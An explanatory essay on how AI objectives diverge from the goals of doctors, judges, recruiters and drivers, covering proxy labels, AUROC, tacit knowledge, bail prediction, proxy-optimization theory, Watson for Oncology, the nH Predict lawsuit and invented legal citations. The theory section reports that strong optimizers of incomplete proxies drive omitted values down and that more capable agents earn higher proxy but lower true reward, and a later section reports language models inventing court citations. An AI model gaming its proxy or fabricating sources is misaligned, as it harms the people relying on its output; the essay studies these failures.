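# When an AI system's objective differs from what domain experts are trying to do: failures in medicine, law, hiring and logistics

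## What it means for an AI's objective to miss an expert's goal

An AI system's objective is the quantity its builders set it to predict, maximize or minimize. This objective can differ from what the doctor, lawyer, recruiter or driver using the system is trying to achieve. When it does, the system may score very well on its objective and still be of little help to its users, or do harm.

In a hypothetical case, a parcel firm buys a route planner. Each morning the planner orders a van's eighty stops to make the total drive as short as possible, and it finds shorter routes than anyone at the depot could. The driver still changes the order most days, because there is nowhere to park near the dental clinic after nine o'clock, the heavy boxes are behind the small ones and cannot come out first, and half the residents of one estate work nights and answer the door only in the afternoon. When the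 driver follows the planner, the van covers fewer miles but returns with more undelivered parcels.

The *practitioner's goal* is what the expert is trying to bring about in a decision. Here, the driver wants to get parcels to customers by the end of the shift without getting a parking fine or unpacking the van at the kerb. The goal includes things the expert has never written down. A *proxy* is the measurable quantity that a system predicts or optimizes in place of that goal, which in this case is distance. Distance is a sensible choice in many ways because every map contains it, fuel costs depend on it, and a shorter route is usually better.

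Many systems also learn from records. Suppose the planner predicts whether a customer will be at home, having learned from old scans in which drivers marked parcels "delivered". That mark is a *label*, the recorded answer that builders train a system to reproduce. Drivers use the same mark when they leave a parcel with a neighbour, so the label overstates how often people are at home. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, use the term *target variable bias* for a systematic difference between the outcome experts care about and the label that stands in for it. Their examples include the cost of care as a label for medical need, re-arrest as a label for reoffending, and supervisors' reviews as a label for job performance.

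The planner's objective doesn't include parking or loading order at all. These are *omitted payoffs*, things that the decision maker values but the objective leaves out.

The *workflow* is the sequence of steps through which someone makes a decision, along with the people, tools and time limits involved. For example, depot staff load the van at 6:30, the route arrives at 7:00, and the driver leaves at 7:15. An *override* is a person's decision that differs from the system's recommendation, as when the driver leaves the estate until last although the planner put it third.

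### What AUROC measures

Published claims that a predictive system works often rest on one number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots, for every cut-off, the share of true cases that the system catches against the share of non-cases that it flags by mistake. In *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained to radiologists that this area is the chance that the system ranks a random true case above a random non-case.

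An invented example of five patients on a hospital ward can illustrate how an AI's objective misses an expert's goal. A system scores each patient's risk of getting worse overnight, and its builders used transfer to intensive care as the label for getting worse.

| Patient | Score | Went to intensive care (the label) | Was in fact getting worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| B | 0.6 | no | no |
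| C | 0.4 | yes | no |
| D | 0.3 | no | no |
| E | 0.1 | no | yes |

The AUROC compares each patient who went to intensive care with each one who stayed on the ward. Two transferred patients and three who stayed make six pairs. A pair earns 1 if the transferred patient has the higher score, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise. Patient A scores higher than B, D and E. Patient C scores higher than D and E but lower than B. The total is five points out of six, an AUROC of 0.83. Random scores would average 0.5, and a perfect ordering would give 1.

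The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score in the table were divided by 100, the AUROC would stay at 0.83, but a doctor who acts on any risk above 10% would now act on nobody. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) make this point in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, using a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. They add that the cut-off for action is a medical judgment about harms. A surgeon who chooses advanced surgery at a 10% risk of cancer accepts up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. The AUROC doesn't reflect that trade-off, so in their view no AUROC is high enough to make a model "useful".

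The last column of the table shows a separate problem. Patient C went to intensive care for routine monitoring after an operation. Patient E was getting worse, but the unit had no free bed. If the ward doctors want to know who is getting worse, the true cases are A and E. Patient A still outranks the three non-cases, but E outranks none of them, so the system ranks three of the six pairs correctly and its AUROC is 0.5. That is no better than guessing, whereas the same scores gave a good AUROC under the original label. A high AUROC shows that a system predicts its label well, but not that the builders picked the right label.

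### Knowledge that experts cannot put into words

Some of the driver's knowledge is missing from the planner only because nobody asked for it. The driver could explain the night shifts on the estate in one sentence. But the driver may also sense from the look of a street that it is about to clog up, without being able to say why. This is *tacit knowledge*, which shows in how someone works but which they cannot fully put into words.

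Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, gave the idea its best-known wording. *The Tacit Dimension* (2009), a reissue of his 1966 book, starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". An earlier article, *Tacit Knowing* (1962), explains how this works. A cyclist stays upright by coordinating many small movements, and may have no idea how, or an entirely wrong one. The cyclist relies on those movements while attending to the ride as a whole, and knows them only through what they contribute to it. Attending to them directly spoils the performance. Polanyi thought that medical diagnosis works in a similar way. A textbook lists the symptoms of a disease, but the list is useless to students until they have learned at the bedside to apply it.

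For anyone building a system from what experts say, a confident but wrong explanation is more worrying than none, because it supplies a false specification instead of leaving a visible gap. Polanyi accepted that some tacit knowledge can be discovered. He conceded that motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill, and that trainers can use the results. But he thought such studies were always incomplete, because a learner who has mastered the fragments must still find the knack of combining them.

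Two decades before *The Tacit Dimension*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle drew a related distinction between knowing that something is the case and knowing how to do something. In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), he imagines a good chess player who passes on every rule and tactical maxim to a bad one. The bad player memorizes them all and still plays badly, because it takes skill to see which maxim fits the position and how to apply it. A further maxim about applying maxims would not help, since applying that one would also take skill, and so on without end. In the same way, the firm could collect all of the driver's rules of thumb and still lack the driver's judgment about when each one applies.

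Philosophers still argue about whether Ryle's two kinds of knowledge are distinct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, his opponents hold that knowing how to swim is knowing a fact, namely that a certain way of moving is a way to swim. Many add that the swimmer must grasp this fact in a special, practical manner. The dispute changes little for people who design systems, because both sides accept that someone who watches a swimmer and is truly told "you could swim like that" may still not know how to swim.

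Polanyi and Ryle wrote about skills rather than goals, but the two are linked by the standard that a skilled person works to. Ryle held that standards govern a skilled performance even when the performer never recites them, and that it is always possible in principle, "if not in practice", to state why the performer tends to succeed. If so, part of what an expert aims at may be visible only in the work. For example, the driver may have no definition of a good round but still recognize a bad one at a glance.

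### Four ways to diverge

The simplest way for a system to miss its users' goal is to predict the wrong quantity. The ward system in the table predicts transfers to intensive care, which depend on free beds as well as on illness. The remedy is to train the system on a label that better matches the users' goal, if one is recorded.

A system can also *leave out some of what its users value*. The route planner measures distance correctly but ignores parking and loading order, which also matter to the driver. Measuring distance more accurately would not fix this. The builders would have to add the missing considerations and decide how much weight to give each one. For instance, they would need to decide how many extra miles a legal parking space is worth, which few drivers have ever quantified.

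Sometimes the system *gives the right answer at a time or place where it is no use*. A route planner may account for everything the driver cares about but send the route at seven, half an hour after the depot staff loaded the van. The driver can then follow it only by unloading. A test on stored data would not reveal this problem, which is one reason why the radiologists and imaging specialists Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, recommend evaluating AI tools within the intended clinical setting and workflow. Fixing the problem may not require any change to the model.

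Finally, a system may *copy recorded decisions without the reasons behind them*. Suppose the firm stops minimising distance and trains a new planner on the routes that its best drivers chose last year. Those drivers always reached the high street before nine because a parking ban began then. In spring the council lifts the ban. The drivers adjust within a day, but the planner keeps sending vans there first because its training data included the routes but not the ban. Often the reasons depend on things that only the person could see or hear. Guerdan and colleagues give the examples of a social worker who weighs what a caller said on the telephone and a physician who has a test result that has not reached the model. Developers have hoped that machine learning would spare them from writing down tacit knowledge, because a system can infer how inputs map to answers. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf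 object in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021) that labels capture experts' answers, or "know-what", but not how they reach them, their "know-how".

One system can diverge from the expert's goal in several of these ways at once, and the boundaries between them are not sharp. The missing parking spaces, for example, could count as a wrong quantity (distance instead of total working time) or as an omitted payoff.

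### Inaccuracy, bad data and dislike of new tools

All four differ from plain inaccuracy. The Oracle Test, a thought experiment that Guerdan and colleagues take from earlier work on child welfare screening, helps to distinguish them from it. The test is to imagine that the system predicts its proxy perfectly and consider which concerns remain. A perfect planner would fix routes that are longer than necessary, but the van would still be unable to stop at the clinic.

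Bad data is a separate fault, though it can look the same to the driver. If a mistyped house number sends the van to the wrong door, recording addresses more carefully would fix the problem. But drivers already press the "delivered" button exactly as the firm instructs, so more careful recording would not show whether the customer was at home.

Users may also ignore a system because they dislike it. A driver may ignore a route planner out of habit, or because it also reports every stop to a manager. To test for this, a trusted colleague could give the driver the same route on paper. If the driver still changes it, the objection is to the route. In practice, objections to the planner and to its routes reinforce each other. A driver whom the planner has sent to a closed street three times may stop reading its routes, including the good ones. Low usage alone is therefore weak evidence that the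 system's objective differs from the expert's goal.

### When the expert is wrong

A good system does not necessarily do what experts do, because experts can be wrong or have motives of their own. This complicates almost every case in this field. The driver may wrongly believe that the ring road is faster, or may leave the flats with no lift until the end of the round in the hope that the shift will finish first. Guerdan and colleagues point to a long line of research in which statistical scores outperform expert judgment on many prediction tasks. In hiring or lending, a system that faithfully copied past decisions would also copy any prejudice in them.

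Experts may be right that they cannot write down what they do, but they also have a stake in this argument about tacit knowledge. Lebovitz and colleagues, drawing on the sociology of professions, note that an emphasis on know-how helps a profession gain legitimacy and fend off challengers who would simplify its work. Other people's aims count too. In a delivery, the firm pays for the fuel, the customer waits for the parcel, and the neighbours have to get past the van.

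An override on its own is therefore ambiguous. The driver may have had information the planner lacked, made a mistake, or acted in their own interest. Telling these apart requires looking at what happened afterwards, using a measure that does not assume either side was right. Such a measure is hard to find because, if no record contains the full goal, nobody can check a proxy against it the way they check predictions against labels. This difficulty causes most of the field's methodological problems.

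### Kinds of evidence

Researchers study the problem through theory, case reports and audits, and each supports a different kind of conclusion. *Theory* works out what must happen when a proxy and a goal differ in a specified way. It can prove that a failure is possible, or unavoidable under its assumptions, but not how common it is. A *case report* describes what happened with one system in one place. It can show in detail how things went wrong, but people write up disasters far more often than uneventful successes, so even many case reports together are little guide to failure rates. In an *audit*, outsiders measure a system's error rate by running it on records or set questions and counting its errors. The auditors have to choose what counts as an error, and their choice is also a proxy.

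In *fieldwork*, researchers spend weeks or months watching and interviewing the people who use a system. Fieldwork is the best source for reasons that nobody wrote down, but it covers few sites and relies partly on what experts believe about themselves. *Experiments on overrides* compare the outcomes of people's decisions with those of a system's recommendations. The comparison is only as good as the outcome measure. For example, if the experimenters score the driver on miles, every detour for a parking space counts as a mistake.

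*Elicitation* is any method of finding out a person's goals, by asking them or by studying what they do. Researchers test these methods by checking whether the elicited goals predict the person's later choices or lead to a system the person finds more useful. In *tests of recent models*, AI systems produce whole pieces of professional work, such as a legal memo or a treatment plan, and experts judge the results. The judges often use a *rubric*, a written list of criteria, usually weighted. A rubric can include much more of the practitioner's goal than a single label does, but because someone has to write it, it still omits whatever experts cannot put into words.

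## Theory of how a proxy comes apart from its goal

Theoretical work on proxies takes two approaches. Statisticians and computer scientists trace how an outcome is recorded in a database to find where the record differs from the outcome that experts care about. Economists and AI researchers study what happens to the things an objective leaves out when a machine optimizes strongly for that objective.

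### How an outcome becomes a label

Guerdan and colleagues trace the path from outcome to label with a causal diagram, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. A child-protection hotline, an example that Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, work through at length, fits the diagram well. A call worker hears a report of neglect and either sends an investigator or closes the case. The diagram has five parts:

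- Y* is the target, the outcome that the expert cares about. Here it is whether the child comes to harm. No database contains it.
- Y is the recorded proxy, such as a second report to the hotline within six months or the child's removal from home within two years.
- X stands for the features that the model sees, such as the agency's records of the family.
- Z is context that only the human has, such as what the caller says on the telephone.
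- D is the decision, which may combine the worker's judgment with the model's score.

Some information (X) influences both the score and the worker, while other information (Z) influences only the worker. In many tasks, the worker's decision (D) then changes both the measured outcome (Y) and the outcome the worker cares about (Y*), because an investigation may bring the family help.

Building a model takes two steps. In the measurement step, the builders choose a rule for estimating Y* from the recorded data. The simplest rule is to treat Y as if it were Y*, and builders often adopt it without noticing that they have made a choice. In the prediction step, they train a model to predict this estimate from X. They can test the predictions on cases held back from training, but they cannot test the measurement rule this way because those cases do not contain Y* either.

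Guerdan and colleagues identify five sources of target variable bias.

| Source of bias | What goes wrong | A case |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The record differs systematically from the outcome it stands for | Callers report poor families again more often, even when the children are in no greater danger |
| Intervention effects | Past decisions changed the recorded outcomes | A family got help after an investigation, so the record shows no harm |
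| Selective labels | An outcome is on record only if the decision went one way | Only an investigated case can end in removal from home, so closed cases lack that label |
| Selection bias | Past decisions depended on people's characteristics, so the data over-represent some groups | Judges rarely released one group of defendants, so a model has little to learn from about them |
| Confounding | Something missing from the data influenced both the decision and the outcome | A caller's account prompts an investigation and also reflects real danger, so investigations seem to cause harm |

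Measurement error can affect any task. The other four arise only when the decision changes the outcome or determines whether anyone observes it. If people guess the number of jellybeans in a jar with a model's help, their guesses don't change the number, so any information they have that the model lacks can only help them correct the model. On the hotline, the same kind of private information shaped the past decisions that produced the training data, and nobody can fully separate its effects afterwards.

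These tasks are also harder because only the outcome of the decision actually made can be observed in each case. A school that allocates tutors needs to know which pupils would fail without one, but it never sees how the tutored pupils would have done on their own. A bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid their loans.

Coston and colleagues set out what statistical corrections require. If the data include every factor that affects both the decision and the outcome, builders can train a model to predict what would happen under a given decision. Some of those factors can be missing when the model is in use, as long as they are in the training data. If important factors are missing from the training data too, researchers can at best put bounds on the answer, or look for something that influenced the decisions and affected the outcome only through them. A hotline's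 data fail the first condition whenever workers act on something a caller said that nobody wrote down.

No correction of this kind proves that Y is a good stand-in for Y*. A useful check is whether a model trained on one proxy also predicts others. Coston and colleagues describe such a check on the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores the risk that a child will be removed from home. Children with high scores were also more likely to have an emergency visit or hospital stay for an injury. That is some evidence that the score tracks harm to children as well as the agency's habits, although two measures can share the same flaw.

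Laboratory research has mostly avoided these complications. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on people making decisions with predictive models, and 66 of them assumed that the proxy was the target, that people and models saw the same information, and that decisions did not affect outcomes. Their own framework covers only single predictions. They did not extend it to systems that generate text or to sequences of decisions in which each choice alters the next.

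### The outcome that would have followed without treatment

A label can accurately record the right kind of event without answering the expert's question. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, develops this point from a well-known 1990s case. Rich Caruana, then a graduate student, was on a team that built models to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. His neural network predicted deaths well, with an AUROC of 0.86. But a second system, which learned readable rules from the same data, produced the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

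According to doctors, the likely explanation was that they treated asthmatic patients more aggressively, often in intensive care, and the extra treatment kept many of them alive. The labels correctly recorded who died after receiving different levels of care, but the doctors wanted to know how likely each patient was to die if everyone received the same care.

Suppose a hospital has 100 asthmatic patients, 20 of whom would die under ordinary care. Doctors send all 100 to intensive care, which saves 15, so the records show five deaths. Among 100 patients without asthma, all of whom receive ordinary care, ten die. A model that perfectly predicted recorded deaths would give the asthmatic patients half the risk of the others, even though they would have twice the risk if both groups received ordinary care. If the hospital sent the asthmatic patients home because of their low risk scores, some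 of them would die.

Tal calls this mismatch *target specification bias*. Depending on the decision, a doctor may want to know the outcome under one treatment, another, or none. Cleaner labels do not help, because they would still describe what happened under the care patients received. More data from the same hospital would repeat the pattern. Tal therefore distinguishes this problem from cases where a different kind of quantity is used as a stand-in, such as health cost for illness, because a better label may be available in those cases.

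Tal models his remedy on the atomic clock. The official definition of the second refers to an undisturbed caesium atom, which no laboratory can provide. Physicists build the best clock they can, estimate how far its conditions differ from the ideal, and include the remaining uncertainty when they report its accuracy. Tal wants builders of medical models to do the same, starting by stating explicitly what the imagined comparison holds equal. This takes medical knowledge, and patients, doctors and insurers may disagree about the right comparison.

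The argument depends on what the user is deciding. Caruana's network predicted the recorded outcome, which is the right target for a manager estimating how many intensive-care beds the hospital will need next week under its usual practice.

### Aims that a prediction leaves out

Even a perfect prediction of the right outcome may leave out some of the payoffs that matter to a decision. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) is the standard study of these omitted payoffs, and also one of the best-known arguments that the experts were wrong. It examines bail. In New York, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. State law tells the judge to consider only the risk that the defendant will fail to return to court. Kleinberg and colleagues chose this decision because the law makes it depend so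 heavily on a prediction.

"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" used records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. It trained a model on part of the data to predict missed court dates from the defendant's criminal record, current charge and age. Judges had released 48.5% of the defendants the model ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear.

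That alone doesn't show a mistake, because a judge may knowingly tolerate high risks. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore compared strict and lenient judges, relying on the fact that chance largely determines which judge hears a case. The strict judges' extra detentions came from all levels of predicted risk. If these judges differed only in tolerating less risk, they would have jailed the riskiest of the people whom lenient judges release. Detaining those people in order of predicted risk, highest first, would have prevented as many missed court dates as the strict judges' extra detentions did, with 48.2% as many detentions.

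The researchers then simulated a policy that ranked all defendants by predicted risk and released those with the lowest risk. At the judges' own release rate of 73.6%, missed court dates fell by about 25%. Alternatively, the city could jail about 42% fewer people without increasing missed court dates.

The simulation had a problem called selective labels, because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated this from the outcomes of released defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They also tested a worst case, in which everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court. Even then, the policy achieved 58% of the predicted fall in missed court dates, or 44% of the predicted fall in detentions.

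Judges may also have had other aims, such as preventing violence or avoiding racial disparities, so a policy could beat them on missed court dates while doing worse on something they cared about more. The researchers therefore compared the simulated policy with the judges on those other outcomes. The policy reduced every category of crime they examined, including the most serious violent crimes, because the defendants most likely to miss court were also much more likely to commit new offences. The model did not use race as an input, and a suitably designed version of the policy reduced missed court dates, detentions, and the share of Black and Hispanic defendants in jail.

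This argument is strong because if a policy does better on every aim, it does not matter how much weight the judge gives to each one. But it works only for recorded aims. A judge might release a high-risk defendant because three children would otherwise have nobody at home. Jailing that defendant and freeing a safer one would leave the number of detentions unchanged but might do more harm, which the data would not show. New York law gives judges little room for such considerations at a bail hearing, so the omission matters less there than elsewhere. Kleinberg and colleagues say it would be "foolish" to draw the same conclusion about sentencing from a prediction of reoffending, because a sentence also depends on deterrence, retribution and remorse, which nobody measures.

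The researchers also trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour, and then released defendants in the order in which the model predicted judges would release them. This did much better than the judges themselves. When judges departed from their usual pattern, perhaps because of a defendant's appearance or their own mood, their predictions seem to have got worse. This is evidence against the idea that judges have valuable tacit knowledge that isn't in the file, at least when success is measured by missed court dates.

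Later work supports part of this picture. Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. But the predicted gains assume that judges would follow every recommendation, and in practice they often override risk scores. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) starts from the uncertainty over whether those overrides add information or error.

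### When a better proxy score means a worse result

In the bail data, the outcomes left out of the model improved along with the one it predicted. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies the opposite situation, in which the things people value compete for limited resources.

Their model describes the world as a list of quantities. A person wants more of each, but a constraint limits how much of everything there can be at once. The person tells a machine about only some of the quantities, and the machine increases those as far as it can. If this process settles at a final state, every omitted quantity ends at its lowest possible level. The proof is that as long as an omitted quantity is above its minimum, the machine can give up a little of it to get more of a quantity it was told about, so it has not yet finished.

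An invented example, not from their paper, shows the effect on total value. A delivery firm has ten hours a week for planning. It spends *a* hours on shortening routes and *b* hours on parking and loading, so *a* + *b* = 10. The value of the work is √*a* + √*b*, so each extra hour on either task adds less than the one before. The proxy counts only *a*.

| *a* (the proxy) | *b* | Value, √*a* + √*b* |
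|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Moving from an even split to *a* = 10 doubles the proxy, while value falls from 4.47 to 3.16. Most of that loss comes from the final hour, which lowers value by 0.84, whereas going from five hours to eight lowers it by 0.23. A firm that had been neglecting its routes, with *a* = 1, would at first gain from pursuing the proxy, and its early results would look like proof that the proxy worked.

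In this example the damage is limited because *b* cannot go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns losses without limit. It requires that any sufficiently extreme change to the world, in any direction, is either impossible or bad. (Formally, for every level of value, the set of feasible states worth at least that much must be compact, meaning closed and bounded.) Under this condition, fully optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes total value below any chosen level, provided that at least one omitted quantity can fall far enough.

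For example, suppose value is −*e*^(−*a*) − *e*^(−*b*), with *a* + *b* = 10 as before, and *b* can go negative, as a debt can. An even split gives a value of about −0.01. If *b* can fall no lower than −5, the machine stops at *a* = 15, where value is about −148. Value falls without limit as the minimum for *b* is lowered.

The theorem fails when people are willing to trade one thing for another at a constant rate. If value were *a* + *b*, every split of the ten hours would be worth ten and the proxy would do no harm. Diminishing returns make the trade harmful, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, with some technical conditions, they are enough to satisfy the theorem's main requirement.

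Actual deployments differ from the model in other ways. The model has one person with fixed wishes, whereas a hospital has patients, nurses and an accounts department. Its machine acts on the world directly and never stops, whereas a driver can ignore a route planner. Many real systems are also too weak to get close to the outcomes at the bottom of the table. The theorem still implies that a proxy can be harmless with a weak optimizer and harmful with a strong one, but it does not imply that a partial objective is harmful at the strength with which a firm currently pursues it. Some experimental evidence supports the concern about strong optimizers. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes a 2022 finding by Alexander Pan and colleagues that more capable agents often earn a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones.

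Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two remedies work within the model. The first is to forbid the machine to change anything its objective does not mention, which is difficult in practice because someone would need to know what those things are. The second is to keep revising the objective so it always covers whatever matters most at the margin. In the planning example, the firm would reward route work while *a* is below five and then switch to parking. The second remedy requires a machine that wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. It also requires people who can tell what they currently lack most, even if they could never write out everything they value.

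### What fills the gaps in an instruction

People often give each other incomplete instructions, usually without disaster. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, use economics and law to explain why. In economics, a complete contract specifies what each side gets for every action in every possible situation. Nobody writes such contracts, because the parties cannot foresee everything, and covering even what they do foresee takes time and money. Some matters are impossible to describe clearly or to prove to a court. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers of AI objectives face nearly the same obstacles, so an incomplete objective is normal and does not by itself indicate poor engineering.

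Their central example is a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. If a vase is in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward depends only on the boxes. A human mover would walk around the vase, even if the contract didn't mention it. The contract also has *implied terms*, obligations that neither side wrote down but that are part of the agreement by law or custom. A mover who broke the vase could lose money, a job or a reputation, and most would also feel bad about it.

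The robot cannot work out what the people around it would consider wrong, and its reward does not penalize actions they would consider wrong. A fixed rule about vases would not solve this. If the boxes contain equipment for trauma patients, the robot should hurry and let the vase fall, unless the patients consider the vase sacred and believe that breaking it will hinder their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want machines that can predict a community's reaction in context, which they regard as a separate task from learning one person's preferences.

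The economics of contracts also suggests how strongly to optimize a proxy. When one part of a job is easy to measure and another is not, strong rewards for the measurable part draw effort away from the rest. A school that pays teachers by test scores gets more test preparation and less creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may produce better teaching. Likewise, in the planning example, stopping at eight hours of route work loses about 5% of the value, while going to ten loses 29%.

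Unlike the theorem about competing quantities, the comparison with contracts is an analogy, and its main claim about outside norms is a conjecture. It remains influential. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) names incomplete contracting among the frameworks behind current approaches to alignment. The analogy is weakest on motives. Human agents have interests of their own, and much of contract theory is about paying them to set those interests aside. A machine has only the objective its designers gave it, but if that objective differs from what they wanted, the two can still conflict.

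The description of what a machine lacks fits the robots of 2018 better than current language models. These models can usually output the rule that a mover should avoid the vase, because they were trained on vast amounts of human writing, where general norms of that sort are common. The customs of a particular ward or depot are often unwritten. A new human employee would not know them either, but could learn them by watching colleagues, asking questions and noticing when someone frowns.

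## Case reports from medicine, law, hiring and school transport

A machine might learn from experts who train it, or from records of their work, what a new employee learns by watching colleagues. Developers have tried both methods, and some of the results are well known because a journalist, a court or an official reviewer investigated after things went wrong.

### Watson for Oncology

IBM built Watson for Oncology to recommend treatments for cancer patients. From 2012, IBM worked with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, whose doctors helped train the program. By July 2018 the program covered 13 cancers, and IBM told Fortune (2018) that 230 hospitals worldwide used its oncology and genomics products.

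That month the medical news site STAT described internal slides that IBM Watson Health's deputy chief health officer had presented a year earlier. The article is in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such reports. According to the slides, IBM's medical specialists and customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations", mainly because Watson had been trained on a small number of "synthetic" cases, which were patients doctors had made up. The right answer for each case was whatever a few specialists in that cancer recommended. Best Practice AI, a weaker source that relies on other outlets, puts the number at one or two per cancer.

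The label was therefore one hospital's preferred treatment for an invented patient, whereas an oncologist using the program needed the best available treatment for a real patient, who might also have other illnesses. In one example from the slides, Watson recommended chemotherapy and bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab carries a prominent warning against giving it to patients who are bleeding severely. The small set of invented patients may not have included anyone like him.

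Location also mattered, because specialists in New York choose among drugs that American regulators have approved and American insurers pay for. A hospital abroad may be unable to get the same drug, or may follow national guidelines that reserve it for a later stage of treatment. If so, even a program that reproduced the New York choices perfectly would give that hospital advice it could not use. IBM seems to have recognized the problem, since it told Advisory Board (2018) that its updates over the previous year had added national guidelines for several cancers.

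Watson's supporters measured success by agreement with a tumour board, the group of specialists who meet to decide a patient's treatment. The Daily Dot mentions a January 2018 study in which Watson agreed with one hospital's board on more than 90% of breast cancer decisions. A rate that high can hide frequent disagreement on hard cases. Suppose that any oncologist would choose the same treatment for 85 of 100 patients, and the other 15 are hard cases. A program that matches the board on all 85 easy cases and only five of the hard ones scores 90%, but doctors mostly want a second opinion on the hard ones. A disagreement also doesn't show whether the program or the board was right. A good board would learn nothing new from a program that always agreed with it, although a small hospital without specialists might still benefit.

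IBM called STAT's account "not an accurate or timely representation". Memorial Sloan Kettering told Advisory Board that the unsafe recommendations came from tests of the system and that no actual patient had received them. The hospital also said it had first trained Watson on real patients' data, before IBM moved to synthetic cases, and it defended the change. A reasonable argument for synthetic cases is that old records show what doctors prescribed before newer drugs existed. But Healthcare Dive reports that IBM insisted Watson's advice relied on real patient data, which is hard to reconcile with the hospital's account.

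The slides came from inside IBM, so they are good evidence that the company knew about bad recommendations. They also included a complaint from a doctor at a Florida hospital, who said, "We can't use it for most cases." But they don't reliably show how often Watson was wrong, and they don't show whether patients did better or worse because of it. STAT reported no deaths from the advice.

### nH Predict

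Many older Americans spend time in a nursing home or rehabilitation unit between leaving hospital and going home. The nH Predict algorithm forecasts how many days this *post-acute care* will last. Its developer, naviHealth, has belonged to the insurer UnitedHealth Group since 2020. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide government-funded health benefits to older people.

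A forecast of this kind helps a family plan roughly when to have a bed ready, but the doctors and therapists treating the patient want to know when the patient can manage safely at home. Past stays are an imperfect guide to this because they may reflect what insurers agreed to pay for, and because two patients with identical records may go home to very different households, one with a healthy spouse and the other with stairs and nobody to help.

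The dispute is about how much the forecast influenced coverage. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29* cites a STAT report that managers had set clinical employees a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the projected number of days. On a forecast of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the goal applied to the average of many patients, staff could have let one stay for 14 days and another for 26, but if it applied to each patient, the second would have lost almost a week of care.

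A strict goal would also make the tool look more accurate than it was, because patients would leave on the predicted day whether or not they were ready. Guerdan and colleagues describe this kind of intervention effect.

In 2023 the families of two deceased patients sued in a federal court in Minnesota, alleging that the tool overrode doctors' decisions. According to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, they also allege, citing STAT, that the company disciplined and fired employees who departed from the forecast, whether or not patients needed more care. Some say they paid up to $70,000 to continue their care. UnitedHealth says it uses the tool only as "a guide", in effect denying that the forecast decides coverage. Both descriptions could fit the same software, depending on whether managers let staff depart from the forecast or punish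 them for it.

No court has yet established which description is right. Becker's reported in *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward* that in February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims and let two continue, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing. At that stage a judge decides only whether a claim could succeed if the alleged facts were true.

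On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents, granting at least part of the plaintiffs' requests in six of seven categories. The order covers how the algorithm works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' judgment. It does not decide the merits of the case, as HMP Global's *It's Getting Hot in Here for Payers* (2026) points out, but the documents could provide rare direct evidence of what a tool's developers were aiming for.

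In August 2026 UnitedHealth and the families suing it were still arguing over which defences the company could raise. UnitedHealth wanted to add a filed-rate defence, broadly the argument that courts may not award damages that would undo prices a regulator has accepted. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the families replied that the deadline had passed more than a year earlier. The court had not yet decided whether the families could sue on behalf of other members. Their expert evidence on that question was not due until 14 September, under a timetable the court had revised in May.

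### Invented citations in court filings

A lawyer must cite past decisions that exist and support the argument, and must be able to produce them if the judge asks. A language model generates text that is likely to follow the text before it. Legal citations have a regular form, with the names of two parties, a volume number, a page, a court and a year, so a model can generate a citation that looks right for a case that does not exist, which makes the error hard to spot by eye.

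The best-known early example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), an injured passenger's claim against an airline in a federal court in New York. The passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and the judge fined them $5,000. The programmer Simon Willison suspected at the time that the publicity would make other lawyers more careful. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) called that assumption naive.

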